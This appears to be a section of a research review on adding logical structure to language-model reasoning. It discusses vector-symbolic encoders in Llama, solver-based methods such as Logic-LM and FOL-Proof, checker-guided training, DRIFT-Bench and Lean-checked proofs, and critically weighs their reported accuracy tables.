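Suppose "nine" is the invented vector (1, 1, 4) and "hundreds" is (2/3, 2/3, −1/3). The first entry of their binding is 2/3 − 1/3 + 8/3 = 3, and the full result is (3, 0, 3). Binding this result with the pseudo-inverse of "hundreds" recovers "nine". The pseudo-inverse keeps the first entry and reverses the order of the rest, which gives (2/3, −1/3, 2/3), and binding that with (3, 0, 3) gives (1, 1, 4). The recovery is exact because "hundreds" is unitary, meaning that binding with it never changes a vector's length. With role vectors that are not unitary, the recovery is approximate.

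A second pair adds noise. Let "tens" be (0, 1, 0) and "one" be (2, 0, 1), which bind to (1, 2, 0). Adding the two pairs gives (4, 2, 3), which represents nine hundreds and one ten. Unbinding "hundreds" from this sum gives (3, 2, 4) instead of (1, 1, 4). The result has a higher cosine with "nine" (0.92) than with "one" (0.83), so a program would still choose the right digit, but by a small margin. In 2,048 dimensions the margin is far wider because the leftover from other pairs is nearly perpendicular to every digit, although the noise still grows with every pair added.

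Digits can also be built by binding copies of the vector for 1, so that 3 is 1 ⊛ 1 ⊛ 1. Binding 3 with 4 then gives seven copies of 1 bound together, which is 7, so binding alone could add small numbers. This works over long chains of binding only if the vector for 1 is unitary, a condition that appears in the preprint *Improving Rule-based Reasoning in LLMs via Neurosymbolic Representations* (Dhanraj and Eliasmith, 2025).

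### From 910 mod 213 to 58

The structured vector for the question contains seven values, each bound to its role:

x = first ⊛ (hundreds ⊛ 9 + tens ⊛ 1 + ones ⊛ 0) + second ⊛ (hundreds ⊛ 2 + tens ⊛ 1 + ones ⊛ 3) + type ⊛ modulo

The researchers added their system to Llama 3.1 8B, whose weights they left unchanged. It works like this:

1. Llama processes two solved examples of the same kind, followed by the question. At layer 17, the system takes the hidden state of the last token, which has 4,096 entries.
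2. The encoder, a single matrix, turns the hidden state into a vector of 2,048 entries that approximates x.
3. The program unbinds "type" and compares the result with the eight problem types it knows. For a similar modulo question, the similarity was 1.03 for modulo and at most 0.07 for any other type. If no similarity exceeds 0.8, the program leaves Llama alone.
4. The program unbinds "first" and then "hundreds" to get 9, and reads the other five digits in the same way.
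5. An ordinary Python function computes 910 mod 213 and returns 58.
6. The program builds a vector for 58. The decoder, another matrix, turns it into a hidden state, and the system averages this with Llama's own. The remaining layers run as usual, and Llama should then output "58".

The system uses vectors to pass the question out of Llama and the answer back in, but Python does the arithmetic on ordinary integers. *Attention as Binding* (2025) interprets transformers in terms of VSAs and describes an architecture as closer to VSA algebra the more directly it encodes roles and values in vector operations. By that standard, the system is only partly vector-symbolic.

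A single matrix is enough for the encoder because binding with a fixed role is a linear operation. A matrix can't add information that the hidden state lacks, so Dhanraj and Eliasmith conclude that the two numbers and the operation are already separable in Llama's hidden state. This fits other evidence of symbol-like structure in trained models, but it doesn't show that Llama uses that structure to calculate.

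The decoder was harder to train. It first learned to rebuild Llama's hidden states from structured vectors, but those hidden states represent a question, and the system has to insert an answer. The researchers therefore trained the decoder further inside Llama to make the correct next token more probable.

### Designed representations instead of SAE features

Dhanraj and Eliasmith prefer to fix the structure in advance because a sparse autoencoder's features may not correspond to single digits. An exact algorithm needs inputs with known meanings, so they train the encoder on labelled examples.

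Supervision alone could provide that. A flat set of labelled outputs, like the slots in AlignSAE, would need 68 outputs, ten for each of the six digit positions and eight for the problem types, and would give the Python function the same information. The researchers don't compare their encoder with such a set, so the experiments don't show how much the algebra contributes. The algebra should have a greater advantage for nested structures such as long formulas, where the number of positions isn't fixed.

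### Accuracy and cost

The questions use random whole numbers from 0 to 999. The researchers keep only the last three digits of products and least common multiples so that every answer fits in one token. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on 2,000 test questions. "Step by step" is Llama with an instruction to explain its reasoning, and LoRA is a set of extra trainable weights about as large as the encoder and decoder. The training data didn't cover the last two tasks, and the program had no algorithm for them.

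| Task | Llama alone | Step by step | LoRA | With the program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modulo | 53.5 | 69.7 | 51.5 | 98.7 |
| Multiplication | 1.1 | 25.3 | 4.5 | 95.6 |
| Greatest common divisor | 62.6 | 93.2 | 74.5 | 94.2 |
| Least common multiple | 2.5 | 10.8 | 2.0 | 87.3 |
| Square, then modulo | 7.0 | 32.7 | 5.5 | 58.9 |
| Bitwise AND | 2.7 | 5.5 | 9.0 | 91.2 |
| Bitwise XOR | 6.7 | 1.1 | 8.0 | 99.4 |
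| Bitwise OR | 4.4 | 7.8 | 10.5 | 97.6 |
| Addition (untrained) | 100.0 | 78.8 | 46.5 | 98.2 |
| Integer division (untrained) | 95.2 | 94.3 | 72.0 | 97.4 |

The paper reports that the method solves 15.4 times as many problems as step-by-step reasoning and LoRA. This figure is an average of the ratios for separate tasks, so tasks on which a baseline scored close to zero dominate it. XOR alone, on which the method scored 99.4% and step-by-step reasoning 1.1%, accounts for two thirds of the average ratio against step-by-step reasoning. Average accuracy on the eight trained tasks is 90% for the method, 31% for step-by-step reasoning and 21% for LoRA, which is still a large gain of about three to four times.

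The baselines were also weak. LoRA made one pass through the training data, while the encoder and decoder had 1,000 passes before their final round of training. The step-by-step reasoning baseline was given no solved examples. The comparison also omits the most obvious alternative, a model that writes "910 mod 213" and passes it to a calculator.

Llama can make mistakes at different steps when it writes out its reasoning. When adding 601 and 106, it wrote that 601 has one ten and got 717 instead of 707. Before combining 513 with 107 bit by bit, it wrote the binary number for 521 instead of 513. For 661 plus 420, it kept adding zeros up to the ten-quintillions place and never gave an answer. Larger models make far fewer such mistakes, but *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) finds that even leading models rely on many reasoning tokens to solve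 calculations. For these models, the main benefit of a method that answers in one pass would be that it uses less computation.

The encoder and decoder add about 17 million weights, or 0.2% of Llama's 8 billion. They add the same amount of computation for each new token regardless of the text's length, whereas attention needs more as the text grows. Human effort is the larger burden, since someone has to define the structure, label the training data and write an algorithm for each type of problem.

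The method also worked on Llama 3.2 1B, raising average accuracy over the ten tasks from 24.3% to 80.5%. The 1B model scored 83% on squaring followed by modulo, compared with 58.9% for the 8B model. Dhanraj and Eliasmith suggest that this task is hard to steer because it takes two steps, but that doesn't explain why the smaller model did better.

### When the encoder misreads the problem

If the encoder reads the tens digit of 910 as 2, the Python function correctly computes 920 mod 213 and returns 68, with no sign that the input was wrong. At layer 17, the encoder misread 0.49% of ones digits, 1.2% of tens digits and 0.57% of hundreds digits. Each question has six digits, so at most about 4.5% of questions had a misread digit. The system failed on nearly 10% of questions in the trained tasks, so at least half of its failures probably happened later, when the decoder had to get Llama to output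 the right answer.

Misreading the type of problem can cause the wrong algorithm to run. Dhanraj and Eliasmith report that this never happened on the trained tasks, and that questions about subjects such as history and ethics stayed below the 0.8 threshold. An integer-division question reached 0.57, with modulo as the closest match. However, Llama's score fell from 100.0% to 98.2% on addition and rose from 95.2% to 97.4% on division, so either the program sometimes intervened on these tasks or the test conditions differed.

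In the master's thesis *Integrating Symbolic Reasoning into Large Language Models*, Dhanraj (2025) tested the encoder under harder conditions, with only 1,000 training examples and questions in several wordings, such as "What is x squared mod y?" and "Compute x squared modulo y." Average accuracy with the matrix encoder fell to 53.6%, compared with 30.7% for Llama alone. On addition and division, accuracy was lower than with Llama alone because the program misidentified the type of problem and intervened when it shouldn't have.

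Dhanraj's solution was a four-layer transformer encoder, about the same size as the matrix, that reads the hidden states of every token in the question instead of only the last. Average accuracy rose to 93.1%, and the average number of misread digits per three-digit number fell from 0.59 to 0.032. The percentages suggest that the test contained only a few dozen questions of each type, so the scores for individual tasks are rough. *Scalable Neurosymbolic LLM Reasoning via Multi-Token Encoding* (Dhanraj and Eliasmith, 2026) extends the test to four- and six-digit numbers and reports that the new encoder remains much more robust as questions get longer.

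This is good evidence that the system can cope with different wordings, but the stability is in the encoder, as it was in ActivationReasoning's weighted sets of features. The new encoder is a separate transformer that works best at layer 2, where Llama has done very little processing, so it may be working out the question for itself. That makes its accuracy weaker evidence about Llama's own concepts than the matrix at layer 17, which indicated how Llama organises a problem.

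### What this means for chains of inference

None of the thesis's experiments tests a chain of logical inferences. The bitwise tasks come closest to logic, since each applies a truth table to pairs of binary digits, but a single call to Python computes the whole result. The program also runs only once, at the end of a question in a familiar format. Dhanraj and Eliasmith leave calculations in the middle of written reasoning to future work.

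The thesis's closest experiment to multi-step reasoning uses the game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers to make 24. The system stores each of Llama's failed guesses as a nested vector, binds it to the number of the attempt, and adds it to a memory vector. A decoder feeds this memory into Llama at layer 17, so Llama doesn't need the old guesses in its text. After training on about 200 problems, the system earned more reward than an unmodified Llama with ten attempts. But the unmodified Llama had no such training, so the gain could come from the training rather than the memory. Testing a trained decoder with an empty memory would have separated the two effects. Dhanraj describes this result, and those from tests on images and a small grid world, as preliminary.

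The 2025 paper suggests extending the method to logic by binding propositions to their truth values and relations. The algebra allows this, but it takes some care. The rule "if bird then animal" could be

if ⊛ bird + then ⊛ animal

Adding the rule "if animal then mortal" gives

if ⊛ (bird + animal) + then ⊛ (animal + mortal)

This sum no longer records which conclusion belongs to which condition. "If bird then mortal" and "if animal then animal" would give the same sum. Each rule therefore needs its own tag, just as 910 and 213 needed "first" and "second". A program could then chain forward by unbinding one rule at a time and replacing each noisy result with the nearest known symbol. This replacement would keep noise from building up over successive hops if it picked the right symbol every time.

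Reading the rules from hidden states would be harder than reading arithmetic questions. The arithmetic questions need only 18 symbols, for ten digits and eight problem types, which cover eight million possible questions. For a PrOntoQA puzzle, the vector would have to represent about two dozen statements, and ordinary text has a far larger vocabulary of concepts. The encoder would need labelled examples of each concept, which is why Dhanraj wants a method that discovers such structures without labels, as SAEs discover features.

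## Logical notation and external solvers for written reasoning

When a model writes a rule down as text, a person can read it and a program can apply it without access to the model's weights or hidden states. Some researchers therefore leave the model's internal concepts unchanged and add logical structure to the text it writes, often using a symbolic solver to carry out the inferences.

### Translate, solve, repair

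Logic-LM, which Pan and colleagues published in 2023, set the pattern for this work, and researchers still use it as a baseline. It has three steps:

1. A language model translates the premises and the question into a formal language. "Birds are animals" becomes ∀x (Bird(x) → Animal(x)), which reads "for every x, if x is a bird, then x is an animal".
2. A solver derives the answer from the formulas.
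3. If the solver returns an error message instead, the model receives the message, revises its formulas and tries again.

The notation in step 1 is first-order logic, which adds "for every" (∀) and "there is" (∃) to propositions and rules. The model has to understand each sentence but doesn't have to carry out a chain of inferences. LINC, another system from 2023, translates each problem several times and takes a majority vote among the answers.

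*Non-Interactive Symbolic-Aided Chain-of-Thought for Logical Reasoning* (Nguyen, Dang and Inoue, 2025) lists earlier GPT-4 results for step-by-step reasoning and for Logic-LM, in which the model translates each problem into logical notation for an external solver. Logic-LM raised accuracy from 67.4% to 79.7% on ProofWriter, a set of machine-generated problems that take five reasoning steps. Accuracy also rose from 67.7% to 78.9% on FOLIO, which experts wrote in more natural language, and from 73.3% to 87.6% on LogicalDeduction, which asks for the order of several objects. On PrOntoQA, accuracy fell from 91.0% to 83.2%. Solvers apply PrOntoQA's simple rules without error, so translation errors probably caused the drop.

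### A valid proof of the wrong claim

Suppose a problem states that in a certain zoo only birds can fly, that penguins are birds, and that Pip is a penguin in this zoo. It then asks whether Pip can fly. The premises leave this open, so the right answer is "uncertain". But a model that confuses "only birds" with "all birds" turns the first rule round:

| | Correct translation | Mistranslation |
|---|---|---|
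| Only birds can fly | If x can fly, then x is a bird | If x is a bird, then x can fly |
| Penguins are birds | If x is a penguin, then x is a bird | Same |
| Pip is a penguin | Pip is a penguin | Same |
| The solver derives | Pip is a bird | Pip is a bird, and Pip can fly |

The mistranslated rules lead to "Pip can fly" in two valid inferences. The solver returns a proof and no error message, so Logic-LM's repair step never starts.

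Contradictory translations do more damage. A conclusion follows from some premises if no row of the truth table makes all the premises true and the conclusion false. When the premises contradict one another, no row makes them all true, so every conclusion follows, including both "Pip can fly" and "Pip cannot fly". *Prove What You Can* (Canoğlu and Qara, 2026) uses a prover to settle questions that a language model has left open, and contradictory translations caused 41 of the prover's 52 wrong answers. Some of these contradictions came from the phrase "either … or". Suppose the premises say that a bird with either a ring or a tag, but not both, needs another marker, and that Pip has both and needs nothing more. If the model translates "either … or" as "at least one", the rule applies to Pip and contradicts the premise that Pip needs nothing more.

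A translation can also leave out information the solver needs. *Logic-of-Thought* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes a problem in which people who read books gain knowledge, people who gain knowledge become smarter, and Harry has read *Walden*. LINC's translation left out that Harry is a person and that *Walden* is a book, so the prover couldn't apply the rule about people who read books. In another case SatLM, a similar system, used one symbol for both "has a sense of self" and "has a sense of the minds of others", so the solver couldn't distinguish the two concepts.

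LINC answered 45% of 135 FOLIO problems correctly with GPT-3.5 and 56% with GPT-4. The same models scored 69% and 83% when they answered directly.

### Adding logic without removing the text

Liu and colleagues address this by keeping the original problem and adding logic to it. The model picks out the conditional sentences and writes them as formulas. A Python program then derives new formulas with three laws: double negation, contraposition ("if A then B" gives "if not B then not A") and transitivity ("if A then B" and "if B then C" give "if A then C"). The model turns the new formulas back into sentences and answers the question using both the original problem and the added sentences. In the Harry example, the added sentence is that a person who reads a book becomes smarter. The original problem still mentions Harry and his book, so the model can supply the missing facts.

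This raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on FOLIO from 68.9% to 76.0% when it answered directly. GPT-4 gained less than a point. Liu and colleagues checked the extracted logic for GPT-3.5 by hand or by inspection of each problem, and found errors in 40% of them:

| Extracted logic | Problems | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 81 | 59 | 63 |
| Wrong | 54 | 35 | 40 |

The model gained at least as much from wrong logic as from correct logic, so correct formulas can't be the main reason for the improvement. Consistent with this, removing the Python program that derives new formulas lowered accuracy on RuleTaker, another set of rule problems, only from 59.4% to 59.1%. The prompt may help mostly by making the model restate the conditional sentences before it answers.

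### Checking the translation

With a solver, errors compound across the translated premises instead of the reasoning steps. If a model translates each sentence correctly 98% of the time, and errors are independent, it translates every sentence of a 24-sentence PrOntoQA puzzle correctly only 62% of the time. Errors in irrelevant sentences may do no harm, but the solver can't detect which translations are wrong.

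*FOL-Proof* (Clark and Katz, 2026) checks a model's translations from English into logic against a grammar of English that linguists built by hand. The grammar produces the possible readings of a sentence, and a program turns each reading into a formula. A solver then tests whether the model's formula is logically equivalent to any of these formulas. The check allows several readings because many sentences are ambiguous. For example, "Every student read a book" can mean that each student read some book or that they all read the same one.

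They tested translations by three small models with 4 to 7 billion parameters or so, using a forward-chaining program to answer the questions:

| | ProofWriter | RuleTaker | PrOntoQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model, unchecked: right, of all questions | 40.7% | 62.7% | 52.7% |
| Best single model, unchecked: right, of those answered | 87.2% | 88.9% | 98.8% |
| Checked translations only: right, of all questions | 25.5% | 70.2% | 56.7% |
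| Checked translations only: right, of those answered | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The trade-off for the perfect scores is that many questions go unanswered, because a single sentence that fails the check blocks the whole problem. Language models were much worse at checking. On a set of long sentences, the best of the three accepted 98.8% of correct formulas but also half of the formulas that the researchers had deliberately altered.

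The method's grammar allows sentences such as "Some A is not B" to be read as "No A is B", which English speakers would rarely intend. The test sentences also follow regular patterns, and the researchers had to adapt the program to each benchmark's conventions. The check would not have prevented the error in the Harry example either, because a translation can be faithful to every sentence and still lack a fact that no sentence states.

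### Logic without a solver

The model can also use logical notation to do the inferences itself. In Nguyen and colleagues' Symbolic-Aided Chain-of-Thought, the prompt numbers the rules and shows a few worked examples in a format like a programming language. On the albatross question, the model would write that "an albatross is an animal" follows from "an albatross is a bird" and Rule 1, then add this conclusion to a running list of known facts, the knowledge base. In the final line, it compares the question with the knowledge base and returns true, false or uncertain.

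This is forward chaining by imitation, in a single response. Nothing prevents the model from applying a rule wrongly, but a reader can see which rule it meant to apply. The table gives accuracy with ordinary step-by-step reasoning, then with the notation:

| Model | ProofWriter | PrOntoQA | LogicalDeduction | FOLIO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.8 → 68.7 | 74.0 → 89.0 | 58.0 → 59.3 | 56.9 → 55.9 |
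| Qwen3 8B | 57.8 → 78.7 | 95.8 → 97.2 | 72.7 → 77.3 | 66.7 → 65.7 |
| Qwen3 14B | 62.7 → 77.0 | 97.2 → 97.8 | 81.7 → 86.3 | 74.0 → 65.2 |
| GPT-4 | 67.4 → 77.1 | 91.0 → 100.0 | 73.3 → 86.3 | 67.7 → 74.5 |

Every model made large gains on ProofWriter. On FOLIO, the two smaller models lost about two questions out of 204, and Qwen3 14B lost 18. GPT-4 gained, but its step-by-step score comes from a different paper. Removing the running knowledge base from the notation hurt performance, which suggests that this written list helps propositions persist through the chain. The model can look up an earlier conclusion in the text instead of relying on its hidden states to represent it.

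Nguyen and colleagues attribute the FOLIO result to outside knowledge. In a problem about the tennis player Novak Djokovic, the model's ordinary step-by-step reasoning used the fact that he is a famous athlete, which the premises didn't mention. With the notation, the model kept to the premises. This is an advantage when the purpose is to reason from given rules, but a disadvantage when questions leave out obvious facts needed to answer them.

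### Rules that conflict with training

Outside knowledge does more harm when it contradicts the rules. In *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models small programs and formal rules for what each instruction does. In one version they swapped the meanings of familiar symbols such as "+" and "−", so that 5 + 2 is 3. In another they replaced the symbols with characters from the Caucasian Albanian script, which is rare in training data. The models had to predict a program's final state, the rule that applies at a given point, or the complete sequence of steps.

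One of the eleven models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, performed consistently well on all three tasks, according to CosmicAI's *Exploring the question “Can large language models (LLMs) condition their reasoning…”*, a summary by the institute some of the researchers belong to. It still failed on programs with nested loops and complicated control flow. On long sequences of steps, only a handful of models scored above zero, and the best reached 35%. All eleven date from 2025 or earlier, so newer models may do better.

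QwQ showed the same weakness on the disguised BlocksWorld puzzles that Kharlapenko and colleagues studied, having trouble when "attack" meant "pick up". A solver applies the definitions it is given, so if the rules define "+" as subtraction, it subtracts at every step. The model still has to translate the unusual rule into the solver's language without restoring the usual meaning.

### Training with a checker in the loop

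Cao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the Boundaries of Natural Reasoning*, train models to use a checker while they write. The model reasons in words, then writes a formal version of that reasoning as code. A program runs the code and inserts the result into the text, and the model continues from there. In their example, Alice scores higher than Bob and Charlie, and Diana scores higher than Charlie. A model reasoning in words concluded that Diana scores higher than Bob. A solver can find one ranking in which she does and another in which she doesn't, so the conclusion doesn't follow from the premises.

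The training data began as solutions that DeepSeek-R1 wrote. Claude Sonnet 4.5 split each one into parts, wrote a formal check for every part and predicted what the check would return. The researchers ran the checks and discarded those whose results didn't fit the prediction. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models on what was left and then used reinforcement learning. Average accuracy over six benchmarks of logic, mathematics and science for the 7-billion-parameter models was:

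| Model | Average |
|---|---|
| Base model | 30.0% |
| Fine-tuned on the same problems, words only | 36.3% |
| Qwen's own instruction-tuned version | 43.7% |
| SimpleTIR, which learned to run Python code | 49.4% |
| Fine-tuned with formal checks | 49.8% |
| The same, after reinforcement learning | 51.9% |

The paper's main result is a 10.4% gain over the best baseline that reasons only in words. The gain over SimpleTIR is about 5%. SimpleTIR did far better than the paper's model on the 2024 AIME competition problems (41.0% against 20.8%) and far worse on KOR-Bench, a set of logic puzzles (37.0% against 51.0%). Access to a computer therefore accounts for much of the improvement, and formal checks seem to help mainly with logic. The words-only model that Cao and colleagues trained is a weak baseline because it did worse than Qwen's own release.

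The paper describes the method as penalising fallacies in the middle of a chain of reasoning, but the reward formula contains no term for them. The formula rewards a right final answer, penalises a wrong one, and adjusts the score for format, length and the number of calls to the checker. A model could write a false step, ignore the checker's result, and still get the full reward by reaching the right answer. The checks affect training only as far as they lead to better answers.

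Cao and colleagues at first required every step to end with a verdict of "proved" or "disproved". Models then stopped doing calculations and used the solver to confirm guesses such as A + B = C, which hurt their mathematics. Making the checks optional fixed this. They also report that the checker disproved 39.3% of the steps in chains with right answers and 52.4% in chains with wrong ones. They interpret the first figure as evidence that correct answers can rest on invalid reasoning. However, some of the "disproved" steps were probably sound but badly translated, and the paper doesn't separate these from invalid steps.

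*Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries* (2026) rewards each step that a prover accepts. *Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer* (2026) also trains with formal verification, using ProverQA, and tests whether the skill transfers to other datasets. With this training, Qwen2.5-7B's average score rose from 49.7 to 62.8 on FOLIO and from 48.7 to 67.3 on ProofWriter, while ordinary fine-tuning reached 58.2 and 50.2. This is decent evidence that the model learned something more general than ProverQA's format.

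### Logic gates inside, or a solver outside

Chen (2025), in *A Comparative Study of Neurosymbolic AI Approaches to Interpretable Logical Reasoning*, compares building logic into a network with joining a language model to a solver. The network Chen built for the first approach consists of logic gates. Each neuron has two inputs a and b, and computes

c = σ(w₁a + w₂b + w₃ab + w₄)

where the weights w are learned and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. With w₃ = 10, w₄ = −5 and the other weights at zero, the output is 0.993 if both inputs are 1 and 0.007 otherwise, so the neuron acts as "and". After training, Chen rounds every neuron to the nearest of the 16 possible gates with two inputs. The network reached 78.6% on a medical dataset of 286 cases, against 75.3% for an ordinary small network. On a census dataset, the two were level at about 85%.

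In the second approach, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model writes premises for questions such as whether Leonardo da Vinci trained Jackson Pollock. Another small model translates the premises for Clingo, a logic solver, while a constraint blocks any token that would break Clingo's grammar. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no general-knowledge questions, the constraint cut the share of unanswered questions from 17.8% to 1.5% and raised accuracy from 48.5% to 54.5%. But Llama 2 scored 60.6% when it reasoned in words. Chen attributes most of the gap to translation. For example, one premise might give a date as "1519" and another as "16th century", which the solver can't compare.

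Chen still favours the solver because a person can follow a few lines of Clingo but not reasoning through 640 gates, and because the solver route keeps the language model's knowledge, which the gate network lacks. These are reasonable design arguments, but the numbers add little support. The two systems share no benchmark, as Chen acknowledges, and the solver system performed worse than plain reasoning in words. The comparison also omits methods such as LoCo-LMs and ActivationReasoning, which add logic to a language model and keep its knowledge, so it provides little evidence about most proposals for internal logic.

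### A consistent record and a wrong answer

A solver can confirm that a set of statements is consistent without showing that the model's answer satisfies them. *Residual Drift Dominates Contradiction in Multi-Turn Constraint Reasoning* (Kawada, 2026) introduces DRIFT-Bench to distinguish inconsistent statements from answers that violate consistent ones. Its 816 test problems involve scheduling events, seating people at a table, or matching people to attributes. Each problem runs for four to ten turns. On every turn, the user adds one to three constraints and the model must give a complete arrangement.

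The system extracts the constraints from the conversation into a list called the ledger, and the solver Z3 checks for two kinds of error. Kawada counts a contradiction if no arrangement can satisfy the ledger, and drift if some arrangement can but the model's answer doesn't. For example, an assistant that records "Bob is not on Tuesday" and then schedules Bob for Tuesday has drifted. A program that checked only the ledger would miss this error.

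Kawada compared three ways of prompting with a repair method. The repair method gives the model a report of what failed, including the smallest set of clashing constraints if there is one, and allows two more attempts. The table shows the share of turns with a correct arrangement:

| Model | Best without repair | With repair | Drift, as a share of the remaining errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 28.2% | 30.0% | 100.0% |
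| Qwen3 32B | 31.4% | 38.2% | 98.1% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 53.7% | 68.7% | 99.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 54.0% | 62.7% | 99.9% |

Accuracy fell steeply as constraints accumulated. With repair, gpt-oss-120b was right 93% of the time at the first turn and 40% at the tenth.

The benchmark's design explains much of the last column. Every set of constraints has a solution by construction, so the ledger can become contradictory only if the system extracts a constraint wrongly. Contradictions were rare even before repair, so repair can't have brought them down to near zero. Across all the attempts with Qwen3 8B, Z3 found one contradictory ledger and 12,089 answers that violated a consistent one.

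Kawada concludes that models forget their earlier commitments, but one result suggests a different cause. One prompting method shows the model the whole ledger at every turn, so it has nothing to forget. This method helped gpt-oss-20b by two points and made gpt-oss-120b two points worse. Seating eight people under a dozen constraints is a hard search, and models may fail at it even with every constraint in view. Giving all the constraints in a single message would test whether the problem is memory or search. Kawada used Z3 only to check the model's arrangements, though it could also have found valid ones itself. The experiments cover four open models and no leading commercial ones.

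### What current models score

Canoğlu and Qara tested five models from late 2025 and 2026, mostly the cheaper ones in their families, on 200 problems from PrOntoQA, 182 from FOLIO and 210 of the hardest from ProverQA, which take six to nine steps. In the table, "answer" means that the model gave only a label, "steps" that it reasoned briefly in words first, and "prover" that it used their method:

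| Model | PrOntoQA: answer | FOLIO: answer | FOLIO: steps | FOLIO: prover | ProverQA: answer | ProverQA: steps | ProverQA: prover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 100.0 | 84.6 | 82.4 | 88.5 | 71.0 | 71.4 | 80.0 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 100.0 | 79.1 | 76.4 | 87.4 | 59.0 | 59.0 | 76.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 76.0 | 67.0 | 76.9 | 89.0 | 49.0 | 59.0 | 78.1 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100.0 | 84.1 | 85.2 | 88.5 | 71.9 | 63.8 | 81.0 |
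| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 100.0 | 85.2 | 83.5 | 88.5 | 76.2 | 71.9 | 78.6 |

PrOntoQA is now too easy to be of much use as a test. Four of the five models answer every question correctly without a solver, and the fifth reaches 98% when it reasons in words. ActivationReasoning's 95% looked impressive compared with a small base model's score, but a cheap model now scores higher unaided.

The Hybrid Reasoning method checks single steps instead of whole translations. The model writes a list of derivations, each with the premises it uses, and gives a verdict. A prover checks each derivation separately and discards those it can't confirm. If the model's verdict is "true" or "false", it stands. If the verdict is "uncertain", the prover tries to prove the claim, and then its negation, from the premises and the confirmed derivations. Across four benchmarks, this corrected 326 answers and made 19 correct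 answers wrong.

On ProverQA, the models answered "uncertain" to 47% of the problems that had a definite answer, yet the prover confirmed 95% of the steps they had written. Their unfinished chains were mostly valid and about half as long as the successful ones. These models fail on long chains mainly because they stop too soon, whereas the usual explanation is that small errors accumulate. Steadier concepts might not help a model that stops partway through a correct proof.

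Much of the gain comes from giving the prover a second try at the question, since using the premises alone recovers most of the gain. The average lead over Logic-LM is about five points on both FOLIO and ProverQA, and it is statistically significant. Among individual models, only GPT-5 Nano has a statistically significant lead, and only on FOLIO.

Larger models still have trouble with sufficiently hard problems. On *QMFOL* (2026), which generates logic problems of adjustable size, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 80% with high reasoning effort, and GPT-5.4 scored 60% with reasoning switched off. From the smallest problems to the largest, a fourfold increase in depth and width, accuracy fell by only 9% for Qwen3.5-27B and 13% for the reasoning version of DeepSeek-V3.2, much less than it did for older models on PrOntoQA.

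### Proofs that a program checks

Mathematical proofs can require very long chains of reasoning. Models write these proofs for a proof assistant such as Lean, which accepts a proof only if every step is valid. A solver such as Z3 searches for a derivation itself, whereas a proof assistant mainly checks one it is given. A model can fail many times without harm because Lean rejects the invalid proofs, and the error messages help with the next attempt.

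In 2026 this worked at a much larger scale than in the benchmarks above. About 45% of the mathematics papers OpenAI released in October came with computer-checkable proof code, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026). Anthropic reports in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (November 2026) that dozens of AI agents under one researcher wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

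The guarantee covers only the formal statement, so an error like the one about Pip the penguin could in principle occur in that statement. But Fermat's Last Theorem takes one line to state: if n is greater than 2, no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ. Mathematicians can check that line by eye, and Lean checks the proof, however long it is. In a FOLIO problem, people would have to check every premise this way, even though the whole problem may be only five sentences long.

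These proofs weaken the argument that reliable long chains of reasoning need logic inside the network. The models that wrote them have no built-in taxonomy or rule engine, and nobody has shown that their concepts are stable in any of the three senses. Exact checking of the text was enough to make the chains reliable. But checking can't translate ordinary language into formulas, a step in which a model must recognise that "can" and "has the ability to" are the same concept and that a sense of self and a sense of other minds are different ones. If logic inside the network has an advantage, it is more likely to be in this translation, or in tasks where a model has to answer without writing out its reasoning.
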